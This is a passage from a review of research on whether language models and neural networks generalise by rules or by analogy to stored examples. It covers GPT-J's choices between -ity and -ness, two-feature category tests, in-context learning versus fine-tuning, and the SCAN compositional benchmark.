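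Hofmann and colleagues ran each model in two versions. The type version counts each word once, however common it is, while the token version counts every occurrence in the Pile. Counting tokens changes the hits and the scope in the rule model, and in the exemplar model it amounts to multiplying each word's similarity by its frequency.

### "Pepulative"

The versions differ in how they handle the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule model predicted "pepulativity", because the matching rule with the highest confidence adds -ity to adjectives in -tive. The type version of the exemplar model also predicted "pepulativity", but it relied on similar words. For adjectives in -lative, the Pile contains 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness, so most of the neighbours take -ity.

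The token version chose "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred. One of the closest real words is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. Counting each noun once would give the two suffixes equal support, but the token version counts every occurrence, so "manipulative" supports -ness about 59 times as strongly as -ity. A single word can't have this effect in the rule model, because a general rule has to come from at least two different words.

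### Which model predicted GPT-J's choices

The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the twelve prompts.

| Adjective class | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

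The two models tie exactly on the regular classes, because every version of both predicted -ity for all the words in -able and -ness for all those in -ish. GPT-J departed from this pattern in -ish only twice, with "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both under the same prompt. Hofmann and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that such slips arise because GPT-J is still influenced by the part of the word before -ish, even though it has no bearing on the choice. GPT-J was less regular with words in -able, where it matched the models' predictions 89.3% of the time and chose -ness in the remaining cases.

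In the two variable classes, the rule and exemplar models agreed on only 54% of the words, so one could predict GPT-J's choices much better than the other. The token-based exemplar model predicted them best in both classes. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that analogy best explains GPT-J's behaviour in these classes and that rules cannot be producing all of its nouns.

The lead is small, however. In -ive, the token-based exemplar model beat the token-based rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or one to two words out of 50, and the difference was not statistically significant. In -ous, it beat the best rule model by 4.6 points, or about two words. Random guessing between the two suffixes would match GPT-J half the time, so the exemplar model was only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect prediction.

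The type-based exemplar model did worst in both classes, behind both rule models, so similarity to stored words helped only when combined with token frequency. Token frequency made the rule model slightly better for -ive adjectives and worse for -ous adjectives. The result supports the token-based exemplar model more clearly than it supports exemplar models over rule models in general.

No simple model could have scored close to 100%, partly because GPT-J's choice for the same word can change with the prompt, whereas each cognitive model makes a single choice per word. The cognitive models work from the sounds of words, while GPT-J also has information about meaning and receives text in pieces. The researchers calculated a noun's probability by adding up the log probabilities of its pieces, which tends to give a lower total for nouns that split into more pieces. Some of GPT-J's choices may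 therefore reflect how a word splits, which neither cognitive model takes into account.

### Real adjectives and the effect of frequency

The tie in the regular classes left open the possibility that GPT-J might have a rule for -ish and use analogy only for -ive and -ous, much as Pinker and Prince had proposed a division between rule and analogy for the past tense. To examine this with real words, Hofmann and colleagues took all 48,995 adjectives in the Pile that belong to one of ten classes and have a noun in -ity or -ness. They then checked whether GPT-J preferred the noun that appears more often in the Pile.

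| Adjective class | Different nouns in -ity | Different nouns in -ness | GPT-J prefers the more frequent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| -ed | 62 | 4,786 | 98.6% |
| -ing | 2 | 1,600 | 98.9% |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 99.5% |
| -less | 3 | 2,020 | 99.9% |
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89.6% |
| -al | 9,133 | 1,011 | 88.4% |
| -ar | 2,433 | 214 | 89.6% |
| -ic | 6,215 | 617 | 86.7% |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 84.2% |
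| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 78.8% |

Overall, GPT-J preferred the more frequent noun 89.5% of the time. Across classes, the proportion of -ness in its choices had a correlation of 0.995 with the proportion in the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues took the close match for individual words as a sign that GPT-J has stored many of the nouns.

That argument works only for -ive and -ous, where the adjective's ending is a poor guide to the noun's. At most 1,034 of the adjectives in -able can have a more frequent noun in -ness, so a rule that always chose -ity would have been right for at least 90.7% of them, slightly more than GPT-J's 89.6%. The same rule would have been right for at least 88.9% of adjectives in -al, 91.2% in -ar and 90.1% in -ic. In the four -ness classes, a rule that always chose -ness would also have done about as well as GPT-J or better.

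The test of frequency is more informative about the regular classes. For this the researchers used only adjectives with one of the two nouns in the Pile, such as one with a noun in -ness and none in -ity. They defined GPT-J's confidence as

log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not occur)

and compared nouns that occur up to 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. According to the theories that Hofmann and colleagues had in mind, a speaker who has a rule doesn't store the words that the rule produces. Confidence should then be the same in both groups. But GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns in every class and under every prompt, even in the four classes that almost always take -ness.

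Frequency also mattered more in some classes than in others. Where GPT-J was already confident about rare nouns, as in -ish, being common raised its confidence by a smaller proportion. To measure the competition between the endings in a class, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of adjectives that prefer -ness. H is 0 if they all take the same ending and 1 if they divide equally. The entropy of a class accounted for 75% of the variation in the effect of frequency. An exemplar model would explain this by the neighbours. All the neighbours of an adjective in -ish point to -ness, so a strong memory of its own noun adds little. The neighbours of an adjective in -ive disagree, so the memory counts for more.

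The frequency effect is good evidence against a strict division in which GPT-J stores irregular nouns and builds regular ones afresh each time, but it does not show how GPT-J forms new regular nouns. In their introduction, Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rules. Such a model would also be more confident about common nouns, because it would have memorised them. Training a language model to predict text should lead it to give common words high probabilities, however it handles new ones.

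The variation between classes does not rule out this possibility either. A learner with a near-certain rule for -ish and an uncertain one for -ive would also gain more from memory for -ive adjectives. Part of the pattern may come from the researchers measuring the increase as a proportion of the starting confidence. If being common added one unit of confidence in every class, the increase would be 50% from a starting point of 2 and 20% from 5.

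### People count words and GPT-J counts occurrences

Earlier research had concluded that people extend a pattern according to how many different words show it, not how often those words occur. On that view, "manipulativeness" should count once in a speaker's judgement of "pepulative", however many times the speaker has met it. To see whether people and GPT-J differ in this way, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the -ity and -ness nouns for each invented adjective. Each person judged half of the list, so every adjective received 11 votes. The researchers also gave the list to GPT-4, a much more capable model. The next table shows how often each model agreed with the human majority.

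| Model | -able | -ish | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, types | 100% | 100% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, tokens | 100% | 100% | 68% | 52% |
| Exemplars, types | 100% | 100% | 76% | 64% |
| Exemplars, tokens | 100% | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 89.3% | 99.7% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 100% | 44% | 40% |

In every class, the type version of each cognitive model agreed with people at least as often as the token version. The type-based exemplar model matched people best overall, but it matched GPT-J worst in the -ive and -ous classes. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that both people and GPT-J use analogy, but that people draw on a mental list of words while GPT-J draws on individual occurrences of those words.

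The human majority is an unreliable standard for the two variable classes, -ive and -ous, because people hardly agreed with one another. Hofmann and colleagues' preprint reports agreement of 0.90 for -ish and 0.59 for -able, but only 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All 11 judges chose -ness for "rebelorous", and 9 of 11 chose -ity for "indaminous", but judges were divided on many other words. Thirteen participants leaned towards -ity for adjectives in -ous and nine towards -ness. With votes this close, another group of 22 people could easily produce a different majority for many words. The exemplar model does better with types than with tokens by three words in -ive and six in -ous.

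The participants' background may also have mattered, since all had a university education, whereas much of the Pile is informal writing from the web. People chose -ity for -ous adjectives more often than the type-based exemplar model did. One suggested reason is that some speakers treat -osity, as in "curiosity", as a separate ending.

GPT-4's choices matched people's less often than GPT-J's did in both variable classes, and Hofmann and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 relies even more heavily on token frequency. The preprint's comparison of GPT-4 with the cognitive models gives this inference mixed support. For -ous, the token-based exemplar model matched 80% of GPT-4's choices and the token-based rule model 76%, compared with 64% and 68% for the type-based versions. For -ive, no model matched more than half, so the comparison doesn't explain GPT-4's choices there. The exemplar model's lead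 over the rule model was two words in -ous and one in -ive. The researchers could not obtain probabilities from GPT-4 and instead prompted it to choose a noun, so its answers are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's. They also had no access to its training text, so they had to assume that the Pile resembles it.

People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its prefix, stem and suffix. The researchers also tested whether GPT-J benefits from recognising a word's parts, using 2,835 rare English words with familiarity ratings from an earlier study. People rated the 1,005 words with recognisable parts as more familiar than the rest, while GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities. Across the whole collection of 19,320 words, frequency accounted for 37% of the variation in people's ratings and 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log probabilities. This fits the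 idea that GPT-J tracks occurrences, but probabilities should follow frequency more closely than familiarity ratings do anyway, because they estimate how likely a word is to appear in a text.

### The same contest with other words

Researchers had already compared the two cognitive models several times on how well they predicted people's responses, rather than GPT-J's, and the better model varied. Albright and Hayes (2003) found that the rule model better predicted people's past tenses for made-up verbs. One fault of the exemplar model was that it favoured implausible forms because of a single, very similar verb. For "pepulative", however, the influence of a single similar word made the token-based version of the exemplar model agree with GPT-J.

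Rácz, Beckner and colleagues got a different result in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*, which tested a larger set of 316 nonce verbs. For each verb, people recruited online (111 in total) chose between a regular and an irregular past tense. The exemplar model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with people's choices, compared with 0.39 for the rule model's. For verbs that resemble "drive", however, the rule model did much better than the exemplar model, at 0.64 against 0.37. For verbs that resemble "cut", whose past tense is the same as the present, the correlation was only 0.18 for the exemplar model and −0.19 for the rule model.

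Rácz and colleagues also found that adding the rule model to the exemplar model improved the predictions. Combining the two might also improve predictions for GPT-J, but the comparison tested only single models. Because the results varied so much between verb classes, a conclusion that depends on two classes of adjectives should be treated with caution. The ranking of the models could change with other endings or another rule model.

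The main result concerns a single model from 2021, but the headline of the University of Oxford's news release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, extends it to ChatGPT. The closest evidence for that is the GPT-4 comparison, in which the exemplar model led the rule model by three words out of 100 in the variable classes.

Work on newer models suggests that close neighbours are not always necessary. In their study of "a" and "an", Kim and Lee measured the similarity between each artificial word embedding and its nearest real one, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 for real words and their nearest neighbours. An exemplar model that compares whole words would have had little similarity to use, yet the component that marks a vowel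 sound still governed the models' choice of article. A learner could succeed by attending to that component alone, which is close to having a rule in the sense of Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths. The choice between "a" and "an" is highly regular once the sound is known, so it is more like the choice for adjectives in -ish than for those in -ive.

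## Separating rules from remembered examples with two features

The comparison of -ity and -ness depended on a few words in each class, because a rule and a word's nearest neighbours rarely predict clearly different endings in real vocabulary. In 2021 Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a much smaller test, with made-up names for objects that differ only in colour and shape. A green diamond is a "dax", while a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps". The learner must then name a green circle, a combination missing from its training.

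Let A and B stand for green and purple, X and W for diamond and circle, and 0 and 1 for "dax" and "fep". The training items are AX (0), BX (1) and BW (1), and the test item is AW. Shape alone can't explain the names, since one diamond is a dax and the other is a fep. The only single-feature rule that fits is therefore based on colour, and it always labels AW as 0. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically give this answer.

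An exemplar learner compares AW with all three training items. In a simple relative of the Generalized Context Model, the similarity of two items is e^(−d), where d is the number of features on which they differ:

AW and AX (label 0): d = 1, similarity = e^(−1) = 0.368  
AW and BW (label 1): d = 1, similarity = e^(−1) = 0.368  
AW and BX (label 1): d = 2, similarity = e^(−2) = 0.135

support for label 0 = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.42

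If the learner answers in proportion to this support, it chooses "dax" only 42% of the time. The figure depends on how often each item occurs. Dasgupta and colleagues gave both names equal weight, so AX made up half of the training data. Counting AX twice raises the support for "dax" to 59%, which is still far from 100% but enough for a learner that always picks the better-supported name to answer correctly.

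### Preferring a feature or preferring a rule

A network may label the green circle a fep only because shape is easier for it to learn than colour. To separate this bias from reliance on exemplars, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks in two further conditions and tested them on the same item. The table shows how often each kind of learner should answer 0, counting each training item once.

| Condition | Training items | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
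|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | AX, BW | 50% | 50% |
| New value | AX, BX | 100% | 73% |
| Partial exposure | AX, BX, BW | 100% | 42% |

In cue conflict, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so any departure from 50% reveals a preference for one feature. In the new-value condition (which the researchers call "zero shot"), the learner has never met a circle of any colour. The two measures are:

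feature preference = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5  
exemplar tendency = accuracy with a new value − accuracy with partial exposure

In the table, the exemplar tendency is 0 for the rule learner and 0.31 for the exemplar learner. The exemplar learner does worse with more training data because the added purple circle, although it fits the colour rule, resembles the green circle but has a different name.

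Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on points in a plane, using learners whose workings they knew. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary had no exemplar tendency, while one that predicts from the distance to stored points had a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones had a stronger tendency.

### Film reviews and faces

For text, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The second feature was whether the review contained the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. On the withheld combination, the network scored 84% when "film" was new to it and 30.1% after partial exposure, which gives an exemplar tendency of 0.54.

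This is more than the calculated value for a pure exemplar learner, so something else must have contributed. The network scored only 19.7% in cue conflict, which shows that the word was much easier for it to learn than the sentiment. The experiment used one word and one kind of network, so it can't show how much of the 0.54 came from the word being easier to learn.

The image experiments dealt with this better because they used six pairs of attributes, such as "wearing lipstick" and "mouth open", in photographs of celebrities. The networks were ResNets, a standard type for images. Their exemplar tendency varied with how easy each attribute was to learn, but some of the tendency remained after the researchers controlled for ease of learning. Network size made no difference.

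Blond men are rare in the collection, so they are a natural case of partial exposure. One small ResNet identified them as men 60% of the time when its training data included blond women, and 75% of the time when the researchers removed those pictures. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a comparable effect in transformers learning two rules at once. A network trained on 30% of the possible examples of one rule generalised that rule, but it failed when the researchers added 5% of the examples of the other rule. Larger additions could help.

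Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, which alone could explain a network's behaviour. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore tried other mixtures with the same correlation. Accuracy rose almost to the new-value level, so the correlation alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. But the higher accuracy is not surprising, because these mixtures reached 0.58 by including some examples of the test combination.

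### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

An experimenter can give a transformer the three training items either by training it to store them in its weights or by putting them in its input. Learning a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure design to compare the two methods in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

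They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items, each made of two strings of 32 numbers, one per feature. To test what the networks had learned in their weights, they kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the rest of the input with irrelevant items. The networks followed the one-feature rule every time in all ten runs.

To test in-context learning, the researchers gave other networks sequences of twelve labelled items followed by a query. They changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so the networks had to look up the answer in the sequence. The query always belonged to a class already in the sequence, so applying a rule and comparing with exemplars worked equally well. When the researchers then withheld a combination, the networks chose the two competing labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would. They did not choose a third available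 label, so they weren't guessing at random.

The result for learning through weights seems to contradict the earlier one for reviews and faces, where networks that also learned through their weights leaned towards exemplars. The results may differ because Chan and colleagues supplied the two features separately and made them equally easy to learn, whereas a network trained on reviews or faces has to learn to detect sentiment or lipstick.

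Pretraining on language changed the in-context result. Chan and colleagues gave a language model with 70 billion weights a prompt stating that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", with each statement repeated six times in shuffled order. The model then had to name a blue triangle. When a cue-conflict prompt left out the red square, the model tended to answer by colour. Adding the third item moved its answers towards whichever feature the rule used, colour or shape. This effect was partial, weaker with 7 billion weights, and almost absent with 1 billion.

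Chan and colleagues suggested that language contains so much rule-like structure that a large enough model learns to look for rules in its input. They produced the same change in a small transformer by training it on sequences that could only be solved with the rule. Enlarging the small transformers without changing their training data did not have this effect. Chan and colleagues did not test what the language models had stored in their weights, because that would have required controlling the pretraining data.

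### Comparisons since 2022

Chan and colleagues' largest model predates ChatGPT, and later studies have revised both halves of their contrast. In *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) used five colours and five animals, with the colour setting one coordinate of a location and the animal setting the other. Nine of the 25 pairs were used for training, covering one animal in all five colours and all five animals in one colour. A transformer trained from scratch on these pairs learned them but failed on the other 16.

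A transformer trained on many related tasks could work out the other 16 from the nine examples in its input, especially when related examples were grouped together. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did well without this training. All three models did poorly when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates.

This is the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found in small transformers, which tended to use the rule when learning in weights and exemplars when learning in context. But a network succeeds in the two-feature test by ignoring one feature, whereas here it has to combine what it knows about two. In-context learning also doesn't seem to be inherently rule-based or exemplar-based, since in both studies the networks' earlier training determined whether they used a rule.

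In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model, the same made-up information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which means further training of the weights. For example, they gave it the statement "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether it then preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. The model did better with the information in the prompt. In a similar test with descriptions of fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model got almost nothing right, while the prompted model got almost everything right.

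Lampinen and colleagues also withheld combinations of rules. They invented a procedure resembling differentiation, which turns 35^x into x^35 and "sin" into "meep", and has a further rule for products. The model might practise on exponentials times polynomials and on logarithms times sines, then be tested on an exponential times a logarithm. Prompting worked better with only a few examples, while fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Whether prompted or fine-tuned, the model handled withheld combinations about as well as new examples of familiar ones, so recombining the rules added little difficulty. The score measured overlap with the correct answer, so partly correct outputs also earned credit.

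Model size also mattered here, since fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms, in a smaller version of Gemini. Fine-tuning also worked much better when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the training documents and added them to the data. The model could evidently store these conclusions in its weights, but ordinary fine-tuning often didn't lead it to draw them.

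In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (April 2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, and found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning. Each language was a set of strings that a small grammar could generate. The models passed if they gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model close to a perfect score, whereas in-context learning scores varied widely and depended on which symbols the language used.

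Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to unequal data, poorly tuned training and measures that aren't comparable. The tasks also differ. Recognising more strings from a familiar grammar mostly requires learning from many samples, while reversing a relation requires an inference from one statement. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on altered grammars, where the two methods did equally well but handled only the grammar closest to the original. Because these grammars had changed rules, the test didn't show whether the models could recombine known ones.

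The two ways of learning can also interfere with each other. Russin and colleagues found that when a network solved a task from its input, it made few errors, so its weights changed little. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that, in a simple two-layer transformer, an association already stored in the weights weakens the training signal for in-context learning. A model's behaviour on a new combination may therefore depend on which way of learning developed first.

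### Making similarity give the wrong answer

The exemplar learner favours neither answer in the two-feature test, so it will often be right by chance. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses a rule for which similarity strongly favours the wrong answer. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if its neighbourhood contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single cell in the neighbourhood therefore changes the answer.

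Suppose the neighbourhood has three cells and the experimenter withholds 101, whose answer is 0. Its closest neighbours, 001, 111 and 100, all have the answer 1. The similarity formula above gives the correct answer only 26% support. The study proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get the withheld case wrong, yet a two-layer transformer reached up to 100% on it. This shows that a transformer can go beyond similarity to its training items, at least in a tiny artificial world, but not how often large models do so.

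### The same statistics without the rule

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, changed the task itself by leaving the rule out of some versions. Players uncovered tiles on a 7 × 7 board, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern.

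For each rule, the researchers also made boards with similar statistics but no rule behind them. They trained a network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. Starting from a random board, they then redrew the tiles one by one according to the network's predictions, and repeated this 20 times. The resulting boards closely matched the originals in how many tiles were red and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, with small exceptions for two of the rules.

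The researchers tested 800 people, who had no training on the boards, and networks trained for two million games. People did better on the boards with rules, and the networks did slightly better on the matched boards. Three other types of network, including a transformer, showed the same overall pattern as the first networks. Some networks trained only on boards with rules still did better on the matched boards, which were not in their training.

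This is good evidence that people and the networks relied on different things, but the explanation is less certain. People already know what a rectangle is. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the matched boards may contain patterns that other networks find easy, because a neural network generated them. There were also exceptions. People did no better with the symmetry rule than without it, and the main network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses.

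### How far two features are from a language

An experimenter who chooses every training item can calculate in one line what each mechanism would do. The same calculation requires far more work and more assumptions for a model like GPT-J. The small designs also ensure that the model was not trained on the test item.

Two-feature tests leave out most of what makes language difficult. A word has many features, including its sound, meaning and frequency, and the learner isn't told which ones matter. A language learner also has to produce a word form or a sentence, rather than choose between two labels. Many patterns have exceptions, so a learner that always chose the simplest rule would get the past tense of "go" wrong. A learner that prefers rules in a two-feature test may therefore not prefer them in grammar.

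Tests with small artificial languages lie somewhere in between, and their results are mixed. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini such languages in the prompt. o3-mini generalised much as human adults do when learning word forms, but it was rigid or relied on exemplars when learning grammatical patterns that depended on context. The psychology review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that people also vary, using rules when items are easy to confuse and exemplars when items are distinct.

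## SCAN and the jump test

In 2018 Lake and Baroni published a dataset that combines the tight control of a two-feature test with a small language. They called it SCAN because it simplifies the earlier CommAI navigation exercises. It pairs commands such as "jump twice" with the actions that carry them out.

### From commands to actions

The commands use 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", plus "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The outputs use six actions, one for each of the four verbs and one for each direction of turning (LTURN and RTURN). A small grammar produces 34 basic phrases, from "jump" to "run around right". Each phrase can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is

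102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910

Every command has exactly one correct output, which follows from a short list of rules. If double brackets stand for the actions that carry out a phrase, x for any phrase and u for one of the four verbs, the rules include:

⟦x twice⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧  
⟦x₁ and x₂⟧ = ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦x₂⟧  
⟦x₁ after x₂⟧ = ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧  
⟦u opposite left⟧ = LTURN LTURN ⟦u⟧  
⟦u around left⟧ = LTURN ⟦u⟧ LTURN ⟦u⟧ LTURN ⟦u⟧ LTURN ⟦u⟧

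Take "jump opposite left after walk twice". The rule for "after" swaps the two halves, and the other rules then fill in each half:

⟦jump opposite left after walk twice⟧  
= ⟦walk twice⟧ ⟦jump opposite left⟧  
= ⟦walk⟧ ⟦walk⟧ LTURN LTURN ⟦jump⟧  
= WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

The meaning of "jump" matters only in the last line. Someone who knows the rules and then learns "jump" can carry out all 7,706 longer commands that contain it.

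### Random and longer commands

Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained nearly every version five times. The best version overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in memory.

The best network scored 99.8% when trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest. Training on just 4% of the commands, about 840, was enough for 93%. These scores are weaker evidence of composition than they seem, because even with only 2% of the commands in training, every unjoined phrase in the test also occurred in training, eight times on average. To get a new command right, the network mostly had to join two phrases it had already been trained on.

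A second split tested productivity. The training set contained the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%, and the LSTM succeeded almost only on the shortest of the new outputs. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

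*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the length split also withholds a combination. "Walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions, so no command with this pattern appears in training, but about 80% of the test commands contain it. A low score could therefore come from the length or from the missing pattern.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, separated the two causes. A standard transformer numbers positions from the start of the sequence, so if its training outputs stop at 22 actions, it is never trained on position 30. They used the distances between words instead. With training outputs of up to 26 actions, which include the missing pattern, this change raised the accuracy of one kind of transformer from 21% to 100%. At the original limit of 22, accuracy rose only from 2% to 20%, so fixing the position problem left the missing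 combination mostly unsolved. It was still a problem in 2026, when the language models that Fu and Liu trained on this split scored between 12% and 23%.

### Why "turn left" was easy and "jump" was not

For the jump test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every command that did not contain it. They repeated the bare command until it made up about 10% of training. They then tested the networks on all the longer commands with "jump". They also ran the same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command.

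The best network scored 90.3% on "turn left" and 1.2% on "jump". Lake and Baroni attributed the difference to the training outputs. "Turn left" appeared in training only on its own, but many other commands, such as "walk left" and "run around left", gave the network examples of LTURN among other actions. JUMP occurred in training only as the whole output for "jump".

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test. In training, "jump" still occurred only by itself, but its action now appeared in thousands of outputs, and a transformer scored almost perfectly. The high score on "turn left" is therefore poor evidence that a network can use a new command after training on it only in isolation.

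Lake and Baroni also added a few longer "jump" commands to training. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. They argued that a learner that used rules would not need to build up evidence this way. But the figures are averages over five runs, so individual networks could have improved more suddenly.

In a small translation experiment, a network learned from 10,000 short English sentences paired with their French translations, plus 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"). It then translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy" correctly, "he is daxy". It got all eight right when "tired" replaced "daxy", but "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

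This result depended heavily on the training setup. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words instead of relying on one summary of the sentence. They also ended training when performance on a separate set of examples stopped improving. Their network correctly translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences into French and 54.2% into English.

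### What the errors and internal states showed

Lake and Baroni examined the errors of a typical run to see whether the 90% accuracy on "turn left" could come from a network that had learned the rules but sometimes slipped. The network got 45 of 1,208 commands wrong, and all 45 joined two phrases, one of which was "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). For example, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. Occasional slips should be more common in long commands or fall at random, and a person who understands "and" and "turn left" would be unlikely to fail on the shorter command.

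The same kind of network, trained on the "jump" split, got only two longer commands right in a typical run: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both outputs begin with a single JUMP, the output paired with "jump" in training.

Lake and Baroni also examined the encoder's final state, the list of numbers that summarises a command. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The nearest commands to "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest to "jump" were "run" (0.15) and "walk" (0.13), hardly closer than "turn right" (0.12). "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while the nearest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). The network evidently did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so it had no basis for treating it like them.

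### Old words in a new combination

This finding weakens the original conclusion. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, acknowledged that the network might have failed the jump test because it had trouble learning a new word quickly, rather than because it could not combine words. They therefore made new splits from words that the network had seen many times. In the best-known split, the training set includes "around left" and "right" with every verb but never includes "around right". The network has to work out what "around right" means from the parallel between left and right. The table shows how the LSTM did on four such splits.

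| Withheld from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| "right" directly after any verb | 23.5% |
| "opposite right" after any verb | 47.6% |
| "around right" after any verb | 2.5% |

After training on "around right" with the other three verbs, the network easily extended it to "jump". In another experiment, training on the phrase with only one other verb was almost enough. Without any example of "around right", the network failed, although it handled both words well in other commands. It also did badly on "run right", which is shorter than commands it handled well, so length does not explain the failure.

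Loula and colleagues then added commands with "around right" and a single verb, a few at a time. Accuracy on "jump around right" rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 examples and peaking at 512. The network also made odd errors, such as executing "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failing on "walk around right" alone, where it turned left once out of four times.

The network was good at replacing one verb with another inside a phrase it had practised, but bad at building the phrase itself. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concludes that recurrent networks generalise in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way", which fits these results well, at least for the LSTM.

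### More verbs

A model trained on SCAN has only three verbs from which to learn how verbs behave, while a person who hears "dax twice" already knows thousands. Patel and colleagues therefore added invented commands with other verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same grammar as "walk". They removed original examples to keep the training set from growing, and "jump" still appeared only once, by itself.

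As the number of verbs grew, both LSTMs and transformers improved on the unchanged test until their scores were nearly perfect. A transformer could do well with about 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. With 100 ordinary verbs and ten isolated ones, the best transformer scored 94.5% on all ten. But the networks needed several commands for most of the verbs, and they struggled when a few verbs had hundreds of commands each and most had only one.

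This result is stronger evidence of generalisation than the score on "turn left", because neither "jump" nor JUMP appears in any combination during training. However, it does not show whether the networks used a rule. As the number of verbs rose, the stored representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. Patel and colleagues suggest that the network then treats "jump" like the verbs closest to it, which would be a form of analogy.

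Another of their experiments gave a result closer to what a rule would produce. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then trained it on the original SCAN data with all its weights frozen except the word representations and the output layer. It scored almost perfectly on "jump". The frozen part worked for a verb that was absent from the first round of training, much as a rule works for any value of its variable. When all the weights could change in the second round, the network did very poorly, so the general procedure was easy to lose.

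### Simple networks and the reversed task

Bastings and colleagues instead objected that a network can do well on SCAN without much composition. Most commands translate phrase by phrase, so a network can go through a command and output the actions for each phrase, counting repetitions as it goes, without referring back to its earlier output.

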